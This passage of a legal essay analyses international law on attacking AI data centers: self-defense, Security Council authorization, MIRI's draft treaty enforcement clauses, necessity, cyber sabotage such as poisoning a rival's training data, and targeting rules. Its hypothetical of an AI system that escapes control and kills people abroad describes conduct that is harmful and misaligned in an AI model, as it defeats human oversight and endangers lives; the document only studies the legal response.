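| Military project, before the order is known | May not strike | May not strike | May strike |
| Military project, with the order to attack | May not strike | May strike, if the system is likely to work and nothing short of force would protect the victim | May strike |
| Commercial training run | May not strike | May not strike | Arguable, depending on how grave the threat is |
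| Escaped system, before it does any harm | May not strike | Disputed; probably may not strike | May strike |
| Escaped system, while it is killing people abroad | Disputed | Disputed | May strike, if that would help |

The order makes the difference in the military case. The president's speech is evidence of hostility and may be an unlawful threat of force, but speeches alone did not persuade most lawyers in Iran's case. The order lets the threatened state identify a particular attack with a date. That state still has to consider whether moving the submarines or changing how they communicate would defeat the plan, in which case it does not need to bomb anything. Dinstein would let a state act once its enemy had set out on an apparently irreversible course, but that test might not be met here, because the army can stop the training run at any time.

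The commercial run is much closer to what AI companies do now. Nobody has planned an attack, the company's acts are not the government's, and the founder's forecast may be wrong. The run might count as an imminent armed attack only under the 2002 American doctrine, which almost no other government has accepted.

The escaped system is a hard case because the harm is as bad as that of a military attack, but there may be no attacker. If an armed attack requires intention, none has occurred. Johnston considers the lack of intention irrelevant, but the victim must still show either that a state is responsible or that an armed attack need not come from a state. Buchan's foreseeability test would be relevant to whether a state is responsible. A state would not automatically be responsible for a company's mistake, but it would be if its army had released the system without adequate testing.

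Before using force, the victim should ask the host state for permission. Corn and Jensen list consent among the exceptions to the ban on force, and a government whose own power grid might be attacked next has good reason to agree. If it refuses, the victim has a stronger claim than in the other cases that the host is unwilling to act, and here people are already dying. The victim would still have to target the machines running the system. Because the system left the laboratory before the killing began, destroying the data center that trained it might not stop the attacks. Some of the servers now running it could be in the victim's own territory, where the victim could shut them down without having to justify using force against another state.

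## Legal grounds other than self-defense, and sabotage short of force

Self-defense is a poor legal ground for stopping an AI project that nobody intends as an attack. A government might instead ask the Security Council to authorize force, rely on a treaty that allows such strikes, or plead an emergency. It could also choose sabotage too limited to count as force.

### Authorization by the Security Council

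Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, which opens Chapter VII, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions or, if it considers sanctions inadequate, authorize force. A threat to the peace need not involve an armed attack or any hostile intention, so the Council could lawfully authorize a strike on a data center even if no state could justify the strike as self-defense.

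The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. It found such a threat in white minority rule in Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and in Somalia's famine and civil war in 1992. In Resolution 1540 (2004) it applied the phrase to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and required every state to pass laws to keep them from terrorists. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though without invoking Chapter VII. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held in 1995 that the Council has wide discretion but must respect the Charter's purposes and principles. An AI system that was killing people in several countries would clearly qualify as a threat to the peace, and a training run could too if enough Council members believed the warnings about it.

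A Security Council finding of a threat allows states to use force only if the Council also authorizes it, usually by permitting "all necessary means", as it did in 1990 for the liberation of Kuwait. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors and argued that resolutions from the Kuwait war still allowed the strikes, but Russia and China rejected the argument.

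A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes under Chapter VII, so the United States or China could veto action against its own data centers. Companies in those two countries train the most capable models, and either government could also veto action against data centers in an allied country. The Council could therefore act only against a project that no permanent member wanted to defend. After a veto, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, but most lawyers doubt that a recommendation can legalize force that the Charter forbids.

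### The draft treaty's Protective Actions

Advocates of a worldwide ban on superintelligence have tried to supply a legal basis themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty online with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would forbid the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), limit training runs and put large clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. Article XII deals with enforcement through "Protective Actions", in nine paragraphs:

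1. The parties recognize that developing ASI anywhere on earth threatens all of them. They cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and declare that it "may require pre-emptive actions".
2. A party may act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is working toward ASI in violation of the treaty or "imminently intends" to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder steps come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
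3. Protective Actions may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware.
4. The parties must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
5. No party may use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources.
6. The acting party must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies its targets and sets out the conditions on which it will stop.
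7. The action ends when the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the acting party decides that the threat has abated.
8. The parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, an act of aggression or a justification for force, and not to retaliate.
9. An Executive Council reviews each action. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can order more monitoring of the offender, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it.

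Paragraphs 1 and 2 loosen the law of self-defense considerably. Even the writers who allow the earliest strikes against an imminent attack require that someone has planned that attack, but these paragraphs require only that the AI work be imminent. A few states cannot change the meaning of Article 51 for other UN members by agreement among themselves, and if their treaty conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails under its Article 103.

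Paragraph 4 protects civilians less than the law of armed conflict, which forbids excessive civilian harm even when the mission requires it. The Fourth Geneva Convention also bars special agreements that reduce its protection of civilians. Paragraph 6 is stricter than the Charter in requiring a public explanation, but the acting state would still have to report to the Security Council if it claimed self-defense.

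Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a revised version in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It replaces the central agency with a coalition in which the United States and China do most of the verification. Article XII is almost unchanged, but the body that reviews Protective Actions is different. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China and decide unanimously, so either could block a finding that its own strike had been unnecessary. In the conference version of July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

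### Whether a state can agree in advance to a foreign strike

Valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful toward the consenting state. This rule is Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts often treat as a statement of customary law. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that a state may consent in advance. But consent must be freely given, clear, and actually expressed by the state. It also covers only what the state agreed to, so consent to foreign troops staying for one year does not allow them to stay for two.

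In paragraph 8 of the draft treaty, the parties promise not to regard a strike as aggression, but they never expressly consent to strikes on their own territory, so that consent must partly be inferred. One added sentence could fix this. It is harder to deal with a government that agreed to the treaty years ago but objects when a strike is imminent. In 2011 the Institute of International Law, an association of leading scholars, concluded that a treaty is not enough for military assistance and that the state must also make a specific request at the time. If the same applies to Protective Actions, advance consent fails in the case it was meant to cover. The opposing argument is that states often bind themselves to things they later regret, and that the power to do so is part of sovereignty.

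Two existing treaties come closest to advance consent. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that if Britain, Greece and Turkey could not agree on a joint response to a breach of the island's constitutional settlement, each reserved the right "to take action" with the "sole aim" of restoring it. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, days after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. Cyprus had long argued that "action" did not include force and that the clause would violate the Charter if it did. The Security Council demanded an end to the foreign military intervention without ruling on the clause. Turkish troops went on to occupy more than a third of the island and are still there. The treaty's stated aim did not prevent this, so the similar limit on Protective Actions in paragraph 5 of the AI treaty may do little to restrain a state that is already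 using force.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act is a better model. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, in which every member has a seat, makes that decision, whereas any single party could decide on a Protective Action. The Union has never used Article 4(h) against an unwilling government. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article. Burundi refused the force, and the heads of state declined to send it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union would need the Security Council's authorization, which Article 53 of the Charter requires for enforcement action by regional organizations.

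States might also join the AI treaty under pressure. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, presents the freedom to make and own chips without a "protective response" from other states as an incentive to join. A small country could in effect have to choose between signing and risking an air raid. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat of force. Coercion also invalidates consent outside treaties. The Nuremberg tribunal denied that Austria had consented to annexation by Germany in 1938, and added that coerced consent would not have excused the annexation.

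### States outside the treaty, and the ban on force as a peremptory norm

Advance consent cannot justify a strike on a state that never gave it, and a state outside the treaty breaks no rule by exceeding the training limit. *An International Agreement* would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025, so an ordinary company in a country outside the treaty could exceed it with a commercial product.

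A state that withdraws from the agreement must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterward. As precedent, MIRI cites Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council adopted those sanctions, and it can bind every UN member. The resolution therefore supports action through the Council, and it did not authorize force.

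The ban on force may also invalidate the whole treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. The International Law Commission has concluded that such a treaty is void in whole and that the conflicting clause cannot be severed. If Article XII conflicts with a peremptory ban on force, the rest of the treaty would therefore be void too, including the limits on training and the chip inspections.

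Whether a treaty allowing strikes on data centers conflicts with the peremptory norm against force depends on two disputed points, the first of which is the role of consent. Governments often invite foreign troops, and lawyers generally accept that these invitations do not conflict with the norm. Many therefore hold that it forbids only force without consent. On that view, the parties could allow strikes on one another, if consent given in advance is valid at all, but not on states outside the treaty.

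The peremptory norm may also cover only some uses of force. The annex to the International Law Commission's (2022) conclusions lists the prohibition of aggression, not the wider ban on force. Writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Herbert could leave open whether the norm covers lesser uses of force, because that invasion was plainly aggression. Lawyers could not avoid the question so easily under an AI treaty. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory, though it lets the Security Council decide that an incident was not grave enough to count. An air raid on a gigawatt campus would probably be aggression, while seizing a small shipment of chips might not be. The parties' promise in paragraph 8 not to call a strike aggression would not settle the matter, because states cannot escape a peremptory norm by renaming what it forbids.

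MIRI could have avoided some of this risk. The notes to *An International Agreement* say that similar treaties often leave such threats implicit, and defend spelling them out on the ground that clear threats deter better. But explicit wording gives a violator a legal argument that the whole treaty is void. The parties could put the Protective Actions in a separate treaty, so that the training limits would survive if that treaty were void. They could also seek Security Council authorization for any strike on a non-party, for which the United States and China would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. In the draft, an appeal to the Council is only one of several steps to try before using force.

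### Necessity and countermeasures

If an AI system escaped its developer's control, a government might plead necessity. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation in an emergency that nobody intended, if:

- breaking it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community;
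- the obligation itself does not exclude the plea;
- the state did not contribute to the emergency.

The classic modern example of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967 and began to leak large amounts of oil. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no government protested. The International Law Commission also thinks the *Caroline* incident was really a case of necessity, from a time when the law on the use of force was quite different.

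The conditions for pleading necessity would be hard, but perhaps not impossible, to meet for AI. The International Law Commission accepts that experts may disagree about a danger, so long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes it. A mere possibility is not enough, and the state making the plea is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. The state must also use any other lawful means that would work, even one that costs more. The plea might fail if the government had been racing to build the same kind of system, because it would have contributed to the emergency.

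The main obstacle to a plea of necessity is the ban on force. Under Article 26 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and the ban on force is generally considered one. Some scholars argue that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, so necessity could excuse a small, brief use of force. Most reject this because the UN Charter already states when force is lawful, and a general emergency exception would undo the limits on self-defense. The wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon, which Britain bombed outside its waters in 1967, was also a very different target from a building in another country. Germany pleaded necessity for occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the Commission cites as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. Belgium raised it at the ICJ in 1999 to defend NATO's bombing over Kosovo, but the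 Court never ruled on it. Even if the plea succeeded, the state might still owe compensation for the damage.

Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Freezing the other government's assets in breach of a treaty is an example. Countermeasures cannot justify a strike, because under Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility they may not affect the obligation to refrain from force. They also require an earlier wrongful act, and no rule now forbids a state from training a large model.

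A treaty that limited training would change this. A party that broke the limit would commit a wrongful act, and the others could respond with countermeasures short of force. Under the Commission's articles, if breaching a treaty radically changes the position of all the other parties, as with a disarmament treaty, each of them counts as injured. The right to take countermeasures may be the more useful legal effect of MIRI's proposal, since it does not depend on consent to bombing. But a countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and the injured state must normally first call on the other to comply. Secretly corrupting a model beyond repair would therefore be hard to justify.

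### When sabotage counts as force

Governments usually decide whether a cyber operation is force by applying the same scale-and-effects test they use to identify an armed attack. An opinion article in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, gives the example of opening a dam's floodgates above a town, which would do as much harm as a missile. On this view, stealing data and causing purely financial losses would not count as force. The details remain unsettled. After some members objected, a UN working group removed from its July 2025 report a sentence clarifying when a cyber operation amounts to force.

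Stuxnet is the precedent lawyers know best. This malicious software destroyed many of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. It was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. The National classes it as an armed attack, along with the 2015 hacking that cut electricity to parts of Ukraine. That seems too strong for Ukraine, where power returned within hours. Corn and Jensen point out in their Lieber Institute summary that no state has claimed Stuxnet was even a use of force. As with the raid on Syria's reactor, though, silence is weak evidence of what governments think the law is, and Iran had reasons not to dwell on its losses.

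A cyber operation that permanently wrecked a data center's machines would probably be force under the effects test, because a bomb could have done the same damage. Governments disagree about whether an operation that stopped the machines for a day without damaging them would be force. France does not rule out that an operation without physical damage can be force, but many governments look for injury or destruction. Corrupting a model so that it performs badly would be the least likely to count as force.

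Sabotage can also be a use of force without being grave enough to count as an armed attack. Under the ICJ's view in *Nicaragua*, the victim could not then respond with force in self-defense. The United States has long maintained instead that any unlawful use of force can trigger that right.

### Sabotage below the threshold of force

Corn and Jensen, who found no case for self-defense against China's AI program, considered what the United States could lawfully do instead. Their main example is data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data so that the finished model is unreliable. They think this would rarely count as force, but it could still violate the rule against intervention, which forbids coercing another state in matters it may decide freely, such as its economic policy. Corn and Jensen argue that whether data poisoning is coercive depends on its purpose. It could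 be unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belonged to China. If it only slowed China's AI work, it might violate neither the ban on force nor the rule against intervention. They stress that the answer would vary from case to case and that they are not advocating such operations.

Their argument suits quiet, limited sabotage better than it suits MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that each side's readiness to sabotage the other be common knowledge, so that neither makes a bid for dominance. The sabotage is therefore meant to make a government abandon a policy, which comes close to the definition of coercion. Sabotage that the victim never notices may be easier to defend, because it doesn't pressure anyone to decide differently.

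Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion without coercion is unlawful because it violates sovereignty. As Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the African Union and France hold that any unauthorized access to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. On their view, poisoning data inside a foreign network breaks the law at the moment of entry. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions for a violation, but a poisoned model might show no fault for months. Britain does not accept that there is a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

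Corn and Jensen's conclusion thus depends on a choice that many governments reject. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward the African Union's position, though that may be premature while several of the states most active in cyberspace resist it. He argues more persuasively that the countries that leave room for such operations now own some of the most valuable AI systems, and that their own legal positions give them little ground to call the theft or poisoning of those systems unlawful. Without a wrongful act, they could not respond with countermeasures, only with lawful but unfriendly steps such as expelling diplomats. Garcia (2026) adds that gaps in these rules have serious consequences for developing states, which have weaker cybersecurity and less power to protest.

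### The MAIM ladder by legal category

The table follows the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, from spying to open war. It splits covert sabotage in two because the legal category depends on whether the sabotage breaks anything.

| Rung | Likely legal category | What could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban; unauthorized access to networks violates sovereignty on the African Union's and France's view | On the American and British approach, it may need no justification |
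| Covert sabotage that only makes the model worse | Below force; possibly coercive intervention or a violation of sovereignty | A countermeasure, if the rival had broken a binding limit and the damage was reversible |
| Covert sabotage that destroys equipment | Probably force | Security Council authorization, self-defense or valid consent |
| Open cyberattack on cooling or power | Force if it causes serious damage or injury; disputed if it only interrupts service; an armed attack if the effects are grave | Security Council authorization, self-defense or valid consent |
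| Physical strike on the data center | Force, and almost always an armed attack | Security Council authorization, self-defense or valid consent |
| Wider hostilities against other targets | An armed attack and probably aggression | Security Council authorization or self-defense |

A state that carries out only small attacks may still give its rival a right to use force. Some governments argue that a sustained campaign of such attacks can add up to one armed attack. The National notes that no court has endorsed this theory, and warns that it would make retaliation easier to justify. However, the ICJ did not dismiss it in *Oil Platforms*, where it considered several incidents together and found that they still fell short of an armed attack. If the theory is right, a state that kept sabotaging a rival's training runs could eventually commit an armed attack, even if no single operation was grave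 enough to be one.

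## What makes a data center a military objective

Even a state with a valid ground for using force may attack only military objectives. A commercial data center is a civilian object by default, so an attacker has to show that it has become a military objective.

### The definition

Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilian objects from military objectives and direct their operations only against military objectives. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. Article 52(2) defines military objectives as objects that pass two tests:

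1. They "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing them, wholly or partly, offers "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time".

An object must pass both tests to be a military objective; otherwise it is civilian. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026), Michael Schmitt points out that words such as "critical" and "essential", though common in public debate about infrastructure, have no bearing on this legal question. A power station can be a military objective even if it is vital, while a souvenir shop is normally protected despite its unimportance.

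The definition is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the Protocol. The US Defense Department uses it in its *Law of War Manual*. Treaties on civil wars contain an identical definition, according to *Military objectives*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia.

An attacker must apply the tests to each object separately. Schmitt writes that Ukraine cannot declare Russia's whole energy sector a military objective, and that an army that has shown one bridge qualifies must still assess the next. Iran's Tasnim news agency ignored this rule in March 2026 when it listed about thirty sites linked to American technology companies as "enemy technology infrastructure".

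### Effective contribution

An object can contribute to military action in four ways:

- **Nature.** Some objects are military in character, such as a fighter aircraft or an air-defense system, and remain targets even when idle. An ordinary data center has no such character, though one built into a military command network might.
- **Location.** The usual example is a bridge on the enemy's supply route. A data center on a military base may also qualify, but usually the base's forces are using it anyway.
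- **Purpose.** This means intended future use. The attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object, not just that it could.
- **Use.** This means what the object is doing now, and it will decide most cases about data centers.

Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting. The US Defense Department requires neither a direct nor a proximate contribution, whereas a study group of the International Law Association called in 2016 for "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt, who quote both in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, consider the threshold relatively low. The amount of civilian use makes no difference to this first test. A power plant that feeds a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. By the same reasoning,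 a data center could pass the test even if only a few of its servers were guiding an army's drones.

Klonowska and Schmitt say a data center clearly contributes to military action when it stores and processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI systems. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, also lists AI support for choosing targets. Klonowska and Schmitt say a data center does not contribute if it holds only the personnel records of government civilians who do no military work, such as the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps is part of the army, so a military owner or tenant is not enough to make a data center a military objective.

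Soldiers' payroll is a borderline case. An army that stops paying its soldiers will not fight for long, which may be enough on the American reading, but payroll files have no proximate link to any fighting. A bank's data center is an easier case. Schmitt wrote in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Lieber Institute, Articles of War, 2021) that a shop does not become a military objective just because soldiers are inside it, and the same should hold for a bank's servers when soldiers have accounts there.

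A company's contract with a defense ministry does not turn its data centers into targets. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon contract for wartime cloud services, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, but it does not show which of their buildings the Pentagon uses. Amazon's cloud division alone has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the building under attack must itself serve the military, or be certain to do so. They add that the United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep military data on American soil or American bases, so the contract is poor evidence that the Pentagon uses a commercial site in the Gulf.

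Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, give contracts more weight. In *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026), they write that a contract for the military use of a center's equipment can be enough to show that the enemy intends to use it. Their view is compatible with Klonowska and Schmitt's if the contract identifies the equipment. A lease on a particular hall is evidence about the building that contains it, but a general agreement with a company that owns 900 buildings is not evidence about any one of them.

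A few data centers have only military customers. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia, for the Pentagon. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told the outlet that a center used solely or primarily for military applications is targetable. That would matter only to a state already in an armed conflict with the United States, because the law on the use of force forbids other states from starting one by attacking such a center.

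### Definite military advantage, and why status can lapse

The US Defense Department's manual explains a "definite" advantage as one that is concrete and perceptible, though it need not be immediate. The advantage must also be military, which for Schmitt excludes economic damage, fear among the population and pressure on the enemy to negotiate. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission counted "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as a military advantage, which he thinks blurred the distinction between military and other advantages. Commercial data centers are tempting targets for that kind of pressure because an outage that stops payments and deliveries is felt within hours, even if it does nothing to the enemy's army.

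If an army depends on a building for current operations, the attacker will usually pass the second test easily. The main complication is that the army may have copies of its data elsewhere. Alcala and Nasu think such backups can remove the advantage of attacking altogether, while *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats them as irrelevant to this test.

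Because the test refers to the circumstances at the time, an object can lose its status as a military objective. A warship remains one because of what it is, but a building that became one through use becomes civilian again when that use ends, unless there is good reason to expect the army to return. Military use can end faster at a data center than at most other buildings, because a cloud customer may be able to move its software to another city in hours. An attacker relying on last month's intelligence may therefore bomb a building that the army no longer uses.

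The timing rule also applies to data centers where a military AI system was once trained. Anthropic built its Claude model partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana, and American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up their air strikes on Iran. When The Intercept asked whether this made the site comparable to a bomb factory, Kalpouzos replied that past work is not enough, but that the site could be a target if the company was still training the model there for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects. Klonowska and Schmitt also think a data center does not become a military objective merely because a model was trained there before the armed forces deployed it.

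### Buildings that serve both civilians and an army

Most data centers that serve an army also serve civilians. "Dual-use" is not a legal category, so such a data center is either a military objective or a civilian object.

Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025) that the term "dual-use" has nevertheless done harm. They trace modern dual-use targeting to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's bridges and electrical grid, and document the range of such objects that the United States hit in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. In their view, calling homes, schools and hospitals "dual-use" casts suspicion on them and makes armies less reluctant to attack them. They also argue that audiences have grown used to seeing these places destroyed whenever an army claims some military use, however poorly documented.

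On the majority view, if any part of a building is a military objective, the entire building is one. The US manual states that "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives". On this view, an army that rents one hall in a data center exposes every other tenant in the building to attack.

The majority view also affects how an attacker counts civilian harm. The United States, Israel and Denmark generally do not count damage to the civilian part of an indivisible building, though harm to civilians inside always counts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that the whole building is a military objective but would count the damage to its civilian part.

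Schmitt, who holds a minority view, finds fault with both the American and the ICRC approaches. Under the American approach, he argues, a minor military use can strip protection from everything around it. The ICRC's approach does not fit the text of the proportionality rule, which counts only damage to civilian objects, because the ICRC has already classified the whole building as a military objective.

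Schmitt's alternative came out of a dispute about the al-Jalaa tower in Gaza, which housed apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel destroyed the tower in May 2021, saying that Hamas was using part of it. Schmitt proposes that if the attacker can identify the part of a building that the enemy is using and strike that part alone, only that part is a military objective, and flattening the building would be an indiscriminate attack. If the attacker cannot do this, the whole building is a military objective. Israel said that it had no way to take down only the floors that Hamas occupied. If so, Schmitt's approach would have allowed it to treat the tower as a single target.

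He knew of no state that had adopted this view. Critics object that the view would impose stricter rules on armies with better weapons. Schmitt answers that the law already does so, since every attacker must take the precautions feasible for it, and a rich army can usually take more.

Schmitt's approach would still protect few data centers from bombs. The servers in a building normally share power and cooling, and a fire or the water used to put it out can ruin machines that the weapon missed. The attacker would also have to know which machines the army was using. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that cloud companies may keep military and civilian data on the same physical equipment, separated only by software. The approach would make more difference if the army rented a walled-off hall at one end of the building, or if the attacker could hack the army's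 servers and leave the rest running.

Moffet and Travers, who work on the law of armed conflict at Queen's University Belfast, argue that an attack on a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it. They rely on the *Tallinn Manual*, whose experts thought a cyberattack on a whole data center that mostly serves civilians would be unlawful if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon against the military servers. Moffet and Travers reason that a bomb can never be that selective unless the military servers are housed separately.

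Moffet and Travers's conclusion does not follow from the experts' example, which depends on the attacker having a more precise option. If the attacker has none, and the building as a whole is a military objective, the bomb is aimed at a specific military objective and the attack is not indiscriminate on that ground. To reach their conclusion, Moffet and Travers would have to treat each server as a separate object even when the attacker cannot target it separately, which goes further than even Schmitt's minority view.

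Alcala and Nasu divide a data center into the building with its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. They would evaluate each component separately instead of treating the center as a single object. Walls and cooling units are rarely military objectives by nature or location, but they may qualify when the center stores military intelligence or provides the computing power for choosing targets.

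Assessing a data center's building, servers and data separately is less protective than it sounds, because the use of the servers can still make the building a target. Alcala and Nasu also think some servers could qualify as military objectives before any army uses them, because of what they would be able to do for one. Schmitt reads purpose more narrowly and excludes "mere capacity for conversion to military use". Governments also disagree about data, which some of them do not regard as an object at all.

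On a campus, the majority view applies to each building separately. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where the army uses only some of the tanks. Those tanks may be targets, but the others remain civilian, even if people call the whole place a "depot" or a "facility". Two buildings generally count as separate even if a tunnel or covered walkway connects them.

Cloud companies sell space by region, not by building, and each region contains several zones of one or more buildings. Reliable intelligence that an enemy's army uses Amazon's Bahrain region would therefore not identify a building that an attacker may lawfully attack.

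### Data centers that only earn money

A data center that does no work for the army may still bring in revenue for a government at war. The United States reads the definition of military objectives to include objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The standard example is oil for export, which pays for weapons. American lawyers also cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the Civil War. The Defense Department reasons in its manual that an object need not offer immediate gains on the battlefield or contribute to a specific military operation.

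Most governments and commentators, including Schmitt, reject the American reading. Nearly every productive business in a country at war helps to finance the war, so the reading has no obvious limit. The military advantage is also seldom definite, because the effect of lost revenue on the fighting depends on markets, budgets and what the government chooses to buy. Hathaway and colleagues add that banks, bakeries and oil wells, which are sometimes put in this category, are just as essential to civilians.

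The two sides disagree only about objects whose sole link to the war is the money they earn. Both accept that a refinery that fuels the enemy's tanks is a military objective because of that use, regardless of its revenue.

On the majority view, a data center that earns revenue but serves no army is a civilian object, however profitable. On the American view, the attacker would still have to show that the data center's earnings sustain the war. That might be possible if a government got most of its revenue from one vast complex that sold computing power abroad, but it would be very hard for a commercial site that pays ordinary taxes. The United States also has an interest in a narrow rule, since it has 45 percent of the world's more than 12,000 data centers, by Moffet and Travers's figures. An enemy that adopted the American reading could try to justify attacking many of those in the United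 States.

### Doubt and verification

An attacker will often be unsure whether an army is using a data center. Under Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Governments have disagreed about whether this presumption also exists in customary law, and how it works. France applies it directly to computer systems. Germany applies it if substantive doubts remain after a careful assessment. The United States used to deny that customary law contained this presumption. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the old manual said the presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects.

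In July 2023, the Department of Defense changed its position in a revision of its Law of War Manual. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise, as quoted in Articles of War's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*. The department described this as a legal duty when it released the revision. But a Lawfare article pointed out that a legal deskbook from the Army's law school states that American forces have no legal duty to presume that an object is civilian.

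No rule states how certain an attacker must be that a target is a military objective. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal addressed the question in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, and Klonowska and Schmitt infer from that case that an attack launched with too little certainty is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. They would weigh the target's value, the attack's chance of success, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Under this approach, an army needs stronger evidence to attack a cloud building that runs hospital systems than to attack a remote site with two or three tenants.

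The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target before striking. Outsiders seldom know what a given data center hosts, so verification could mean intercepting its traffic, recruiting an employee or obtaining the lease. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that provide it. The Intercept had earlier reported that Google executives worried they would not be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud.

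An attacker that cannot find out whether an army uses a data center has to treat it as civilian. It also may not bomb the building to find out, although Iranian state television seemed to give that reason for the strikes on Amazon's data centers.

### Whether data centers should be targets at all

SMEX, a digital rights organization in Lebanon, argues that data centers should not be considered lawful targets because payments, messaging, school exams and government services depend on them. A hospital that lost its patient records, for example, could give someone the wrong medicine. SMEX also believes that destroying a data center today probably causes civilian damage that far outweighs the military advantage. Moffet and Travers write that the law already generally prohibits such attacks. They note that software in data centers helps run water supplies and desalination plants, and that the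 law gives special protection to objects indispensable to the survival of civilians.

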